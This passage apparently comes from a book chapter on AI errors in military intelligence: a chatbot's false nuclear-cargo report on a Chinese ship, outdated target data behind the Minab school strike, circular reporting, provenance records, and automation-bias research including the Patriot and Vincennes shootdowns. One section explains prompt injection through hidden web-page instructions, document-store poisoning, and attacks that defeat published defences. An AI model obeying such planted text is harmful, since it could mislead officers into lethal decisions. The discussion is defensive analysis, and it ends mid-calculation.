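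### The near-boarding of a Chinese ship

During the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated across the US military stating that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, broke the story for CNN on 18 September. Their sources, all unnamed, described this sequence:

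1. An analyst at a special operations command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's manifest, the document that lists its cargo. That intelligence came from US Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii.
2. The chatbot's answer drew on public information and secret signals intelligence (intercepted communications), and wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear-weapons components.
3. The analyst used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.
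4. The military prepared to intercept the ship. Aircraft took off and armed personnel got ready to board.
5. Shortly before the operation, officials looked at the intelligence more closely, found the mistake and called the operation off.

Four people told CNN about the plan to intercept. Only two of them said that armed personnel were preparing to board, according to Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’*. The widely quoted remark that the report "almost started a war" is one source's opinion. Perfil's *Estados Unidos estuvo a punto de abordar un barco chino* notes that the public evidence can't show whether a boarding would have led to fighting.

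The ship's name, the date and the real cargo are not public. Neither the Pentagon nor the Pacific command answered CNN's questions, and CNN couldn't establish whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. The difference may be small. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* quotes a former senior official as saying the internal tools were "mostly just copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick".

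Summaries of the CNN story disagree on whether the chatbot or the analyst brought the public and secret material together, which affects the remedy. Outlook India writes that the chatbot combined the material. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* says the analyst fed both kinds into it. An analyst who supplied the material could have compared it with the answer, but if the chatbot found the material itself, she may never have opened it.

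Two days after the story appeared, news outlets reported a letter from three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons. They asked the defence secretary and the director of national intelligence to give inspectors general, the government's internal watchdogs, unrestricted access to the case. The senators wrote only of a "potential AI-hallucination", and Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* notes that the material they released does not independently establish what happened. They also wanted standards that would ensure "no disseminated intelligence product contains AI-generated errors". No known method of checking could guarantee that, but an inspector could check whether staff followed a narrower rule, such as comparing each decisive claim with its source before release.

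### Where a source check would have caught the error

The error was easiest to catch after the chatbot answered and before its answer went into the formatted report. At that point one person had one claim to check against one manifest, and no aircraft had taken off. The analyst apparently didn't check the claim, or checked it and missed the mistake. TechRadar's *'It almost started a war'* notes that there is no public information about what checks anyone made before the report went out.

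The difficulty of catching the error depends on what kind it was. If the chatbot invented an item, anybody who read the manifest would have noticed it wasn't there. But CNN's sources said the chatbot misidentified the material, which suggests that it misread something real. Suppose the manifest listed "vacuum pumps", which are used in both food packaging and uranium enrichment. An analyst who opened the manifest would find the pumps and might well conclude the chatbot was right. Catching that error takes someone who knows which pumps are suitable for enrichment.

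The second opportunity came when the report was released. The American sourcing rules described in the previous section require analysts to cite the most original suitable source, so a compliant report would have pointed every recipient to the manifest. It is not publicly known whether this report did, and the 30-day grace period for crises would have been far too long.

Officials other than the analyst caught the error when they looked at the original data, late in the process. Perfil reports that they found inconsistencies in how the cargo had been identified. None of the accounts explains what prompted them to look. If a procedure required the check, the system worked, although later than it should have, but if somebody merely had a doubt, the next false report may get through. One caught error doesn't show how often such errors are caught, and a source told CNN that similar hallucinations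 had turned up elsewhere in the intelligence agencies.

### What each hand-over removes

The analyst's second use of AI changed only the layout, but readers trusted that layout. It also made the text harder to recognize as a chatbot's answer than it would have been in a chat window. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* describes the standard report as a format that military decision-makers are used to treating as reliable, and The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* describes this report as "formatted like any other".

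Doubt disappears in a similar way when messages are shortened. On the frigate in the earlier example, a language model might write, "Possibly a civil flight; no matching schedule found." An assistant shortens this to "Possible civil flight" for the summary, and the radar display only has room for "CIVIL". Each edit is a reasonable shortening of the previous text, but the officer sees the aircraft labelled as civil when nobody has confirmed that it is.

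| Hand-over | What tends to drop out | What is public about the ship case |
|---|---|---|
| Source document to model's answer | The exact words of the source | The chatbot misidentified the cargo |
| Model's answer to formatted report | Hedges, and the fact that a machine drew the conclusion | The analyst used AI for the formatting too |
| Report to commander's briefing | The list of sources and their weaknesses | Nothing |
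| Briefing to order | Other explanations for the same evidence | Nothing |

Human staffs also lost doubts this way long before they had computers, but language models make the problem worse. A model that rewrites rough notes as a formal report imitates the firm phrasing of such reports, so it can add confidence that the notes didn't contain. Rewriting with a model also takes almost no effort. Some intelligence officials told CNN that AI was putting analysts under pressure to produce and share reports faster, which leaves less time to compare the finished report with the notes.

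### When one claim returns as its own confirmation

Intelligence staff call it circular reporting when one claim arrives by several routes, its origin is lost, and the copies look like independent confirmation. The odds method from the section on false alarms gives the size of the resulting error. Suppose that a claim has a 1 per cent chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 99, and that a report of it is ten times as likely to appear if the claim is true as if it is false. One report raises the odds to 10 to 99, a probability of about 9 per cent. Three independent reports raise them to 1,000 to 99, or about 91 per cent. If all three repeat one original report, the probability is still about 9 per cent, but an officer who treats them as independent will estimate it at about 91 per cent.

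Careful readers have often spotted copied reports by their wording, because two reports with the same odd phrase or misspelt name probably come from the same source. A language model that summarises each report in new words removes that clue.

The model can also retrieve its own output as evidence. Staff might file the ship report in the document store that their assistant searches. If a commander's aide then asks the assistant whether anything suggests that the ship is carrying nuclear components, it will find the report and answer yes, with a citation. The citation would be genuine, and the report would support the claim. This is not reported to have happened in the ship case. The military response can also look like evidence, because a log entry such as "aircraft launched to track suspected nuclear shipment" gives the next search another document that mentions the shipment.

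Separate agencies can make the same error without copying from each other. An opinion piece summarised in HeadTopics' *AI Chatbot Error Nearly Sparked US-China Military Standoff Over Ship* warns that the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency, the State Department and the military services will probably rely on the same underlying models and overlapping data. If one model misreads a manifest, three agencies that ask it about the manifest may all get the same wrong answer. Asking a different company's model would help somewhat, but models from different companies also share errors, as the citation checks in the previous section showed.

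### Old target data and the school at Minab

A claim can also be false because it is out of date. The most serious known example is the American strike on the girls' school in Minab, which the target database still listed as part of a military base.

Investigators have since learned that an analyst recorded the building's change of use in 2019, but in a digital tool that had no connection to the official target database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on a Los Angeles Times report. That database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual updates. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. Staff reviewed the building several times using seven-year-old imagery and did not correct the entry. According to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, satellite pictures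 had shown the walls, separate entrances, playground and sports markings for years.

An entry reviewed last month looks current, even if the review only confirmed what a seven-year-old picture showed. A display that shows only the "last reviewed" date can mislead even a careful officer, who needs to know when somebody last observed the site.

Accounts differ on whether commanders received a warning. The Los Angeles Times reported that the analyst's note never reached them. CNN had reported earlier that the command ignored a warning that the data were badly out of date, according to *Демократы в Сенате США потребовали расследовать ошибочный отчет ИИ о китайском судне* (2026), a story by the Azerbaijani news agency Report. Both accounts could be true if there were two warnings. Connecting the databases would fix the failure to deliver the note, but it would not stop commanders from ignoring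 a warning they had received.

The role of AI is much less clear than the headlines imply. The Pentagon hasn't published its full investigation, so the following comes from officials who spoke to the press:

- **Reported by officials familiar with the investigation.** Some staff at Central Command relied too heavily on AI, especially the Maven Smart System, and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* takes this from Bloomberg.
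- **Disputed by the vendor.** Palantir said it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". It added that there was no evidence its software was at fault.
- **Not established.** No published account shows that AI put the school on the target list, or that a language model read or described its entry. The Decoder repeats the claim that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day of the war, when the missiles struck the school, but nobody has shown that the school was among them.

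If the officials are right, staff trusted a safeguard that the vendor never claimed to provide. The entry can go through without any malfunction if the analysts assume that the software checks the dates and the company assumes that the analysts do. A source told Bloomberg that Palantir later built tools to re-examine the intelligence behind targets and flag inconsistencies, but no test results are public.

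The officials also blamed pressures that had little to do with software, including the order for an overwhelming opening assault, which shortened the time for finalising targets, and cuts in the staff who work on protecting civilians. An optional procedure called target vetting checks the intelligence behind a target, but it remains unclear whether anyone used it for Minab.

In a campaign this large, even a small error rate produces many errors. Suppose, for illustration, that 0.2 per cent of military sites turn to civilian use each year. After seven years without an update, about 1.4 per cent of entries would be wrong. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, so about 14 of those would be civilian sites if the data were that old. Because nearly 99 entries in 100 would be right, no individual review would look careless.

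A language model that answers from documents has the same problem and can make it harder to see. Because the search ranks passages by meaning, a 2012 report that calls the building a naval facility may outrank a 2019 note about a playground unless developers add a rule about dates. The model will then write, in the present tense, that the site is a naval facility. Some targeting experts hope software can help by comparing each target with public services such as Google Maps and sending mismatches to a person. This check would be useful for a school that operated openly but weak for sites that no public map shows.

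### Planted documents and hidden instructions

Neither case shows any sign that an enemy planted the error. But an adversary who knows that a model reads public documents can exploit it in two ways.

The first method is to plant false content. An enemy who wants a military aircraft to pass for a civilian one could get a fake cargo flight into a public schedule that the frigate's software searches. Human analysts have always faced this kind of deception. Whoever issues a manifest, a press release or a ship's position broadcast can falsify it.

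The second method is to plant instructions, an attack known as prompt injection. A language model receives its orders and its documents as one stream of text. Developers train models to tell the two apart, but nothing in the way a model generates words enforces the separation. An attacker might add a sentence to a web page, perhaps in white letters on a white background, instructing any AI that reads it to describe the aircraft as civilian. A human analyst would not see the sentence, and would find it absurd if she did, but the model may obey it.

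Planted content can be very effective in the laboratory. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) added five false texts per question to document stores holding millions of texts, and the models gave the attackers' chosen answer about 90 per cent of the time. The number of genuine documents offers little protection because the model reads only the handful that the search returns, so the false texts only have to rank near the top. The attackers had a large advantage because they knew the questions in advance. Officers' own questions are harder to predict, but an alert system that sends the same template every time ("assess this track and propose responses") gives attackers much of that advantage back.

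Defences against hidden instructions have often worked better in their developers' tests than against a determined attacker. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences, some meant to stop hidden instructions and others to stop users from persuading a model to break its safety rules. Most of the developers had reported near-zero success rates for attacks. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, they got past most of the defences more than 90 per cent of the time. A vendor's test with a fixed list of known attacks is therefore weak evidence that a defence will stop an enemy who can keep trying.

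An adversary can also get past a good filter by planting many documents. If the filter stops 99 per cent of them and the adversary plants 100, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent, assuming the filter's failures are independent.

A sturdier approach restricts what the planted text can affect. In *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues had one model write a plan from the user's request alone. A second model then read the outside documents but could not change the plan. The system completed 77 per cent of the tasks in a standard test, compared with 84 per cent without the protection. On the frigate, this would stop a web page from making the software send a message or query another database. It wouldn't stop a false schedule from leading the software to write a false sentence, because reading the schedule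 is part of the plan.

None of these experiments used a military system, and the models they tested are no longer current, so the rates won't transfer directly. An armed force can also keep outsiders from adding to its classified data, a protection the experiments didn't account for. But it can't control what outsiders add to public information, and the chatbot in the ship case used both classified and public sources.

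The most useful question about false content is who could have written the source. An airline schedule and a flight-tracking website may both depend on data from the aircraft's operator, so an adversary who controls the operator could falsify both. The ship's own radar doesn't depend on that data. A system could mark claims that rest entirely on material a potential adversary could have written, and the officer could then decline to treat an aircraft as confirmed civilian until other evidence supports it.

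### Provenance records

Provenance is the record of where information came from and what was done to it. For the ship, a full record would have contained the manifest entry in its original words, the name of whoever supplied it, the intercepts, the chatbot's version, the analyst's question, the chatbot's complete answer, and the name of whoever compared that answer with the manifest. If nobody had made that comparison, the last field would have been empty. Software could easily have detected the empty field and either held the report back or printed "nobody has checked this identification" next to the claim.

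Software can protect such a record from tampering. It calculates a hash, a short string of characters, from each file, and changing even one letter of the file produces a different hash. The agency then signs the hash with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the agency signed this exact file. The signature does not verify that the contents are true, so a correctly signed manifest can contain deliberate falsehoods, and a signed target entry can be ten years out of date.

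The record of where text came from is usually lost when an analyst copies a chatbot's answer into a word processor. The report-writing software therefore has to keep this record with the text and mark anything pasted without one as of unknown origin. That is difficult in a military where, several officials told CNN, different organisations use different tools under different safety standards.

### Labels and "100 percent machine-generated" intelligence

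A label on machine-written text helps because readers judge a report partly by how reliable similar reports have been. Suppose that 95 per cent of human-written reports and 70 per cent of machine-written ones are right, and that a fifth of all reports are machine-written. Overall, 90 per cent are right (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.70). Without labels, a commander can only give every report a 90 per cent chance of being right, which is too low for the human-written ones and far too high for the machine-written ones.

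In 2025, Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite imagery, announced a plan to send commanders intelligence products that would be "100 percent machine-generated". Such products are easy to label because no part is written by a person, and the agency can track separately how often they prove right. But the plan also removes the analyst who might have noticed an error, such as cargo that didn't match the manifest. Whether that is acceptable depends on the claim. A reader can check "twelve ships are in the harbour" by counting the ships in the accompanying picture, but "the ship is carrying nuclear components" is an inference that no picture shows.

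Mixed authorship is harder to label and probably much more common. In the ship case, the analyst used AI once to draw a conclusion and once to arrange the page. A single "AI-assisted" stamp would cover both uses, though only the first changed the report's claims. Once most analysts use AI for layout, nearly every report will carry the stamp, and readers will stop noticing it. Labels on individual claims, such as "a model inferred this; nobody has checked it", would stay informative for longer.

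Labels that identify machine-written text also shouldn't depend on the author's honesty or memory. Programs that guess from the wording miss some machine-written text and flag some text that people wrote, so it is better for the writing software to apply the label from its own log.

### Tracing a claim to its first source

With provenance records in place, software can trace each claim back through every summary to its original source, such as a radar return, an intercept, a photograph or a witness. It can then show the officer when, for example, three reports share one origin, which makes circular reporting much less misleading. The software should never treat a machine-written summary as an original source. If it finds nothing behind the summary, the claim is probably a hallucination.

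The same links can also be followed forwards, from a report to everything that relied on it. Once officials knew that the ship report was false, somebody had to find every briefing, database entry and later report that used it, or it could have resurfaced in the next search. Software would find them in seconds by following the links, while asking every recipient to remember what they did with the report could take weeks.

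Tracing a claim to its source takes time when a person has to judge the original evidence. Officials preparing to board a ship apparently had enough time to check the original data, but the frigate's officer has eight and a half minutes. Analysts would therefore have to do most of the tracing when they publish a report, starting with the claims that would change the response if they were false, such as the one line about the ship's cargo.

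## Automation bias: when people follow wrong advice

Officials called off the boarding of the Chinese ship because somebody checked the original intelligence in time. Human review depends on such checks, but people can be less likely to make them when a machine has already given them an answer. Automation bias is the habit of relying on a machine's advice more than its reliability warrants. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) warn that it can lead otherwise knowledgeable people to make obvious errors, using cases from Tesla's driver-assistance software, airliners and air defence. Algorithm aversion is the opposite habit of rejecting a machine's advice even though it is reliable enough to follow.

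### Four outcomes, and silence

Advice can be right or wrong, and a person can follow it or refuse it:

| | Officer follows the advice | Officer refuses the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Correct use | Possible algorithm aversion |
| **Advice is wrong** | Error of commission, possible automation bias | Correct rejection |

The watch officer makes an error of commission if the software wrongly labels an airliner approaching the frigate as hostile and she acts on the label. She makes an error of omission if the software gives no warning and she therefore does nothing, for example by overlooking an aircraft that her radar plainly shows. The table leaves out omissions because there was no advice to follow or refuse. They are also harder to study, because the log contains no recommendation to compare with the outcome.

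Following wrong advice isn't always a sign of bias. Suppose the officer, working alone, correctly tells friend from enemy 80 per cent of the time, the software does so 90 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree in 26 per cent of cases:

0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.18 + 0.08 = 0.26

The software is right in 18 of the 26 cases where she and the software disagree, or about 69 per cent. Without other evidence, she should side with the software in these cases, even though she will then be wrong in a tenth of all cases. To demonstrate bias, a researcher has to show that the person had good evidence against the advice and could have used it.

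A reviewer might never look at evidence that the model's recommendation is wrong, or she might look at it and explain it away. Letting her open the radar record with one less click may help with the first problem but does much less for the second.

### Why people stop checking

Checking a recommendation takes effort, so people are tempted to accept it unchecked. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) group the factors that affect how much people rely on a machine into task conditions (such as difficulty and time pressure), people's trust in the machine and in themselves, and their experience with the technology. An officer with one alert can compare the recommendation with the radar record, but with forty alerts she will probably read the recommendations and skip most of the records.

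A good track record makes it more tempting to follow wrong advice. After 200 correct recommendations, an officer who notices something odd about the next one may reasonably suspect that she has misread the screen. She also gets very little practice at recognising the software's mistakes. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

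This doesn't mean that better software is worse overall. The number of mistakes that get through depends both on how often the software is wrong and on how many of its mistakes the officer catches. These figures are invented for illustration:

| Software's error rate | Share of errors the officer catches | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 70% | 3% |
| 5% | 20% | 4% |
| 1% | 20% | 0.8% |

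Cutting the error rate from 10 to 5 per cent makes the outcome slightly worse here, because the officer has nearly stopped checking. At an error rate of 1 per cent the outcome is much better, but her review removes errors from only 0.2 per cent of cases, compared with 7 per cent in the top row. An armed force that cites human review as its main safeguard would therefore also have to measure the figures in the middle column.

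Horowitz and Kahn cite research showing two causes of algorithm aversion: people distrust a system after it has failed, even if it is normally very reliable, and people confident in their own ability can reject its advice unfairly. So one conspicuous mistake could lead a crew that had checked too little to start ignoring good warnings.

Human intervention can also make things worse. On American aircraft carriers, F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch because the flight computer sets the angle more reliably than they can. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, uses this example to argue that putting a person in front of a machine gives a false sense of security. The example applies best to tasks like a catapult launch, which follows well-understood physics and which the Navy can test repeatedly. It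 applies less well to judging whether an approaching pilot means to attack.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Late on 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado that was descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both men aboard. The battery's screen had shown the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, coming straight at the battery. The battery's crew queried the aircraft's identification friend or foe (IFF) transponder and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

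The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the Royal Air Force's inquiry, lists eight contributory factors. The software defined anti-radiation missiles very broadly, to cover types from all over the world, and a descending Tornado fitted the definition. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure, that its crew didn't know about. The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew could communicate only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. The other factors included the rules of engagement, the aircraft's route and misleading instructions to aircrew about flying without IFF.

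The inquiry also listed the Patriot's firing doctrine and training among the factors. The Army had trained its crews to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". They had practised recognising general threats rather than those specific to Iraq, and had not focused on spotting false alarms. The inquiry thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed.

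On 2 April a second Patriot engagement destroyed a US Navy F/A-18C and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White (The Register, 2004). In the two incidents, the Patriot system had classified one friendly aircraft as an anti-radiation missile and the other as a ballistic missile.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, examined how the Patriot missile defence system performed in the 2003 Iraq war. It found that the system operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software, an approach suited to heavy missile attacks. But the batteries faced only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft made some 41,000 flights. If the system mistook one friendly flight in 20,000 (0.005 per cent) for a missile, it would make about two such mistakes in 41,000 flights. Nearly a fifth of the eleven targets it identified as missiles would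 then be friendly aircraft.

The board judged eight of the same system's nine engagements against the missiles successes and the ninth a probable success. A crew could reasonably conclude from this record that a Patriot can hit a missile, but not that everything the software labels as a missile is one. The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control, which would require new software, displays and training.

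The Patriot crew followed wrong advice, but whether they showed automation bias is debatable. Nearly everything they could see, including the symbol, the direction of flight and the lack of a reply, was consistent with the machine's advice. They had followed their rules of engagement and had little independent evidence to neglect. Their best remaining safeguard was to wait for the same software to correct itself. The excessive trust came largely from the doctrine the Army had taught them. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin similarly argue that if standing procedures call for more trust in software than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with the organisation's senior decisions rather than the operator's psychology.

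### The Vincennes in 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes, which was fighting Iranian patrol boats in the Gulf, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people aboard. In this case the ship's computer data were correct. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry, which the Department of Defense published as *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988).

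The ship's Aegis combat system was tracking an airliner climbing in a civilian air corridor. The crew misread the system's data on altitude, speed and bearing, and concluded that the aircraft was descending at a fighter's speed for a possible attack. The captain ordered two missiles fired at it from 9 miles away. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Clears Vincennes’ Crew*, Fogarty thought that stress, "task fixation and unconscious distortion of data" might have played a major part.

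The Pentagon's first public account contained similar errors. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that the aircraft was outside its normal corridor and diving, at between 7,000 and 9,000 feet and more than 500 miles per hour. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*, Fogarty found that it was inside the corridor and climbing, at 10,000 feet and between 400 and 475 miles per hour.

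Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin present the case as algorithm aversion, writing that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected that identification. The findings in the newspaper's reports show only that the system's measurements were correct and that the crew misread them, which isn't the same as refusing a correct recommendation. Someone who misreads a climbing aircraft's data as a descent may still trust the machine completely. The crew were already in a fight, and the phrase "unconscious distortion" suggests that they saw what they expected to see.

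If the crew had distrusted Aegis, the Navy could have taught them to trust it more. But they misread it, which suggests that the display needed to change. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reports that the defence secretary, Frank Carlucci, promised changes to the devices that show critical information about approaching targets. He also announced psychological testing for Aegis operators.

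Both crews would have done better to check the track again before firing. On the Vincennes, a second look at the altitude might have shown that the airliner was climbing, and in Kuwait a short delay would probably have changed the Tornado's classification. More trust in the machine's label would not have saved the Tornado, nor would more suspicion of the machine's readings have saved the airliner.

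### Ten aircraft and 9,000 people

Accident inquiries can't be used to estimate how common automation bias is, because they examine only cases that ended badly. Horowitz and Kahn therefore ran an experiment with about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. They published it as a preprint in 2023 and in a journal in 2024.

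Participants had to decide whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own country or to an adversary. A guide showed them three features to compare: the taper of the wing, the shape of its tip and the shape of the tail. They practised on five aircraft with no time limit and learned after each whether they were right. They then completed ten test rounds, the last five of which were harder, with 10 or 7 seconds to answer and features partly or entirely hidden.

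After each first answer, a "team member" usually offered an identification, and the participant could keep the answer or change it. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied three things:

- whether the adviser was a human analyst or an AI algorithm;
- whether the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" or was still being tested and trained;
- whether the advice was right.

This makes eight kinds of advice. In a ninth condition, the control, participants received no advice and could not change their answer.

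People changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. They did so most often when the advice came from a well-tested human analyst, and more often in harder rounds. When the adviser was still in training, they changed their answer more often for an AI than for a human. People who had got every practice question right changed their answer after AI advice 18 per cent of the time, compared with over 25 per cent for those who had got none right.

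Horowitz and Kahn's main finding concerns what people already knew about AI. They expected complete beginners to be wary of it, people with a little knowledge to be overconfident, and well-informed people to be somewhere in between. The estimated chance of switching on AI advice followed that curve:

| Measure of AI background | At the lowest level | At the peak | At the highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
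| Familiarity (hearing or reading about AI) | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge (two quiz questions) | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience (programming and using AI tools) | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

The differences are modest, and the right-hand column is the least certain because few participants scored high. The top score on the combined scale was around 0.9, but three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31, and only 25 of 9,016 answered both quiz questions correctly. The statistical model behind the table also allows the curve only one bend, although the raw averages follow a similar pattern.

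A person who switches from a wrong answer to a right one has used the advice well, so switching alone doesn't show automation bias. The 23 per cent figure includes both good and bad switches. Horowitz and Kahn separately compare switches that corrected a mistake with switches that introduced one. Among people who had done poorly during practice, the share of good switches rose from around 50 per cent for those with the least AI background to nearly 70 per cent for those with the most. This is better evidence for the value of knowing about AI than the switching curve is.

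Many participants could barely do the task. The average score in the practice rounds was 2.65 out of 5, and tossing a coin would average 2.5. Someone who is guessing has little to lose by taking advice, so much of the switching may have been sensible.

### West Point cadets and the public

In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They invited 529 cadets taking a compulsory international relations course and offered a tiny amount of course credit; 236 completed the survey. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the nine-country survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger.

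The cadets changed their answers less often and followed wrong advice less often. The numbers need some care, because the study reports two sets of switching rates and calculates its error rates from an unexpected total:

| Measure | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Changed their answer, all rounds with advice | 23% | 14% |
| Average switching rate given in the text | 11.6% | 6.5% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of easy rounds with any AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
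| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of easy rounds with wrong AI advice (model estimate) | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The top row is a plain average over every round with advice. Kahn and colleagues describe the second row as the average across the experimental conditions, with no statistical adjustment. But the conditions were about equal in size, so that average should also be about 23 and 14 per cent. The second row must therefore count something narrower, which Kahn and colleagues don't explain. The cadets' figure is about 39 per cent below the public's in the top row and 44 per cent below in the second, so the comparison between the groups is similar either way. The top row is the better measure of how often people changed their minds.

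The study's headline rates of automation bias, the 9.0 and 3.9 per cent in the third row, understate how common it was. They come from the easy rounds, where participants could have spotted wrong advice by checking the picture against the guide. Kahn and colleagues write that they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but their totals don't fit that description. Each person had five easy rounds, and four of the nine conditions involved AI advice, so the expected number of easy rounds with AI advice of any kind is 1,560 for 702 people. The study's total is 1,592. For 236 cadets, the expected number is 524 and the total is 516. The totals therefore seem to include rounds with right advice as well as wrong, and rounds where the advice agreed with the first answer.

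Only about half of those rounds contained wrong advice, so the share of wrong advice that people followed is roughly twice the headline figure. The last row of the table gives this share, adjusted for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. The public followed wrong AI advice about one time in five (95 per cent interval 15.0 to 21.3 per cent) and the cadets about one time in twelve (4.4 to 12.1 per cent). The cadets' result is based on only 20 errors, compared with 143 for the public.

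The figures for algorithm aversion have a more serious problem. Kahn and colleagues report rates of 45.1 per cent for the public and 44.4 per cent for the cadets, and conclude that both groups were much more likely to reject right advice than to accept wrong advice. But if half of the cadets' 516 rounds contained right advice, the 229 cases of "aversion" would make up 89 per cent of those rounds. The most likely explanation is that the count includes every round in which a cadet's first answer was already correct and the cadet had no reason to change it. The study therefore provides little evidence about how often people reject right advice that they need.

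### What explains the cadets' lower error rate

Kahn and colleagues think that West Point's training in decision-making and AI probably helped, though they say they can't prove it. The cadets knew more about AI, scoring 0.41 on the combined scale compared with the public's 0.25. Slightly more cadets disagreed than agreed that AI is on balance more accurate than humans, while the public leaned clearly towards agreement. However, neither AI background nor attitudes to AI predicted who followed wrong advice once the analysis accounted for which group a person belonged to.

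The cadets may simply have been better at identifying aircraft. They got 77 per cent of the practice questions right, while the comparison group got 52 per cent, which is close to what guessing would produce. The analysis adjusts for practice scores, but five questions with two possible answers each measure ability very roughly. Someone guessing will get four or five right nearly a fifth of the time.

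The groups also differed in other ways. The public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become familiar. Women made up 28 per cent of the cadets and 57 per cent of the public sample, and more of the cadets had studied science or engineering. The cadets had volunteered, and the Army had selected them before training them. Comparing first-year with final-year cadets, or similar cadets with and without a particular course, would give better evidence about the effect of training.

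On this task, the cadets in the study were harder to mislead than the young graduates and students they were compared with. But a 22-year-old cadet answering a survey for course credit is in a different position from a watch officer at two in the morning with an aircraft eight minutes away, so the result may not apply to real alerts. Neither experiment could measure errors of omission, because participants in the control condition had no chance to change their answers.

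### How people respond to a claim of reliability

The cadets responded more than the public did to how well an adviser had been tested. By the study's narrower measure, they switched 8.5 per cent of the time for well-tested advisers and 4.6 per cent for advisers still in training. Whether the adviser was a human or an AI made almost no difference to them. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of "justified confidence", the match between trust and actual accuracy that West Point tries to teach.

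The researchers chose right or wrong advice at random, regardless of how they described the adviser. The "extensively tested" adviser was therefore wrong about as often as the trainee, roughly half the time. The cadets responded to the description without knowing that it was unrelated to the adviser's accuracy. Outside the experiment, it makes sense to trust a tested system more than an untested one.

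The same thing could happen with the confidence-scored alerts that the Pentagon has asked companies to build. An officer trained to consider a system's reliability will probably pay attention to a "0.9" beside an alert, which will help her if the number comes from past results but mislead her if a language model made it up. In the nine-country experiment, people with above-average trust in AI switched substantially more often when they read that the AI was well tested, while a description of its testing made little difference to people with below-average trust.

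### When the advice comes with reasons

The advisers in both experiments gave one word, "friendly" or "enemy", and a sentence about their training. A language model gives reasons for its answer. On the frigate, it might write that the aircraft is probably hostile because it is descending, isn't answering and took off from a military airfield.

A model's explanation could help the officer catch a mistake. If it describes an aircraft as descending but the radar shows it climbing, she has something specific to check, which the label "hostile" alone would not give her. An explanation could also make a wrong answer more convincing. A nervous junior officer may hesitate when the evidence is thin, but a language model can explain a wrong answer as fluently as a right one. The explanation may also have little to do with how the model reached the answer.

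Neither experiment varied the explanation, so we can't tell from them which effect is larger. Kahn and colleagues, drawing on a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, write that simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can make misplaced trust more likely, especially among people who know little about AI. That seems plausible for alerts, since a short explanation may leave out the detail that would expose the error, and a long one takes time the officer doesn't have. The same review found that designs work best when they prompt people to question the advice and verify it independently (see the next section).

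Average performance can hide the harm. Suppose officers who see only the recommended response accept 80 per cent of right recommendations and 40 per cent of wrong ones, and that adding an explanation raises these figures to 90 and 50 per cent. Suppose also that refusing a wrong recommendation leads to a right decision, and that the system is right 90 per cent of the time. The share of right decisions is then:

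without explanation: 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 78 per cent

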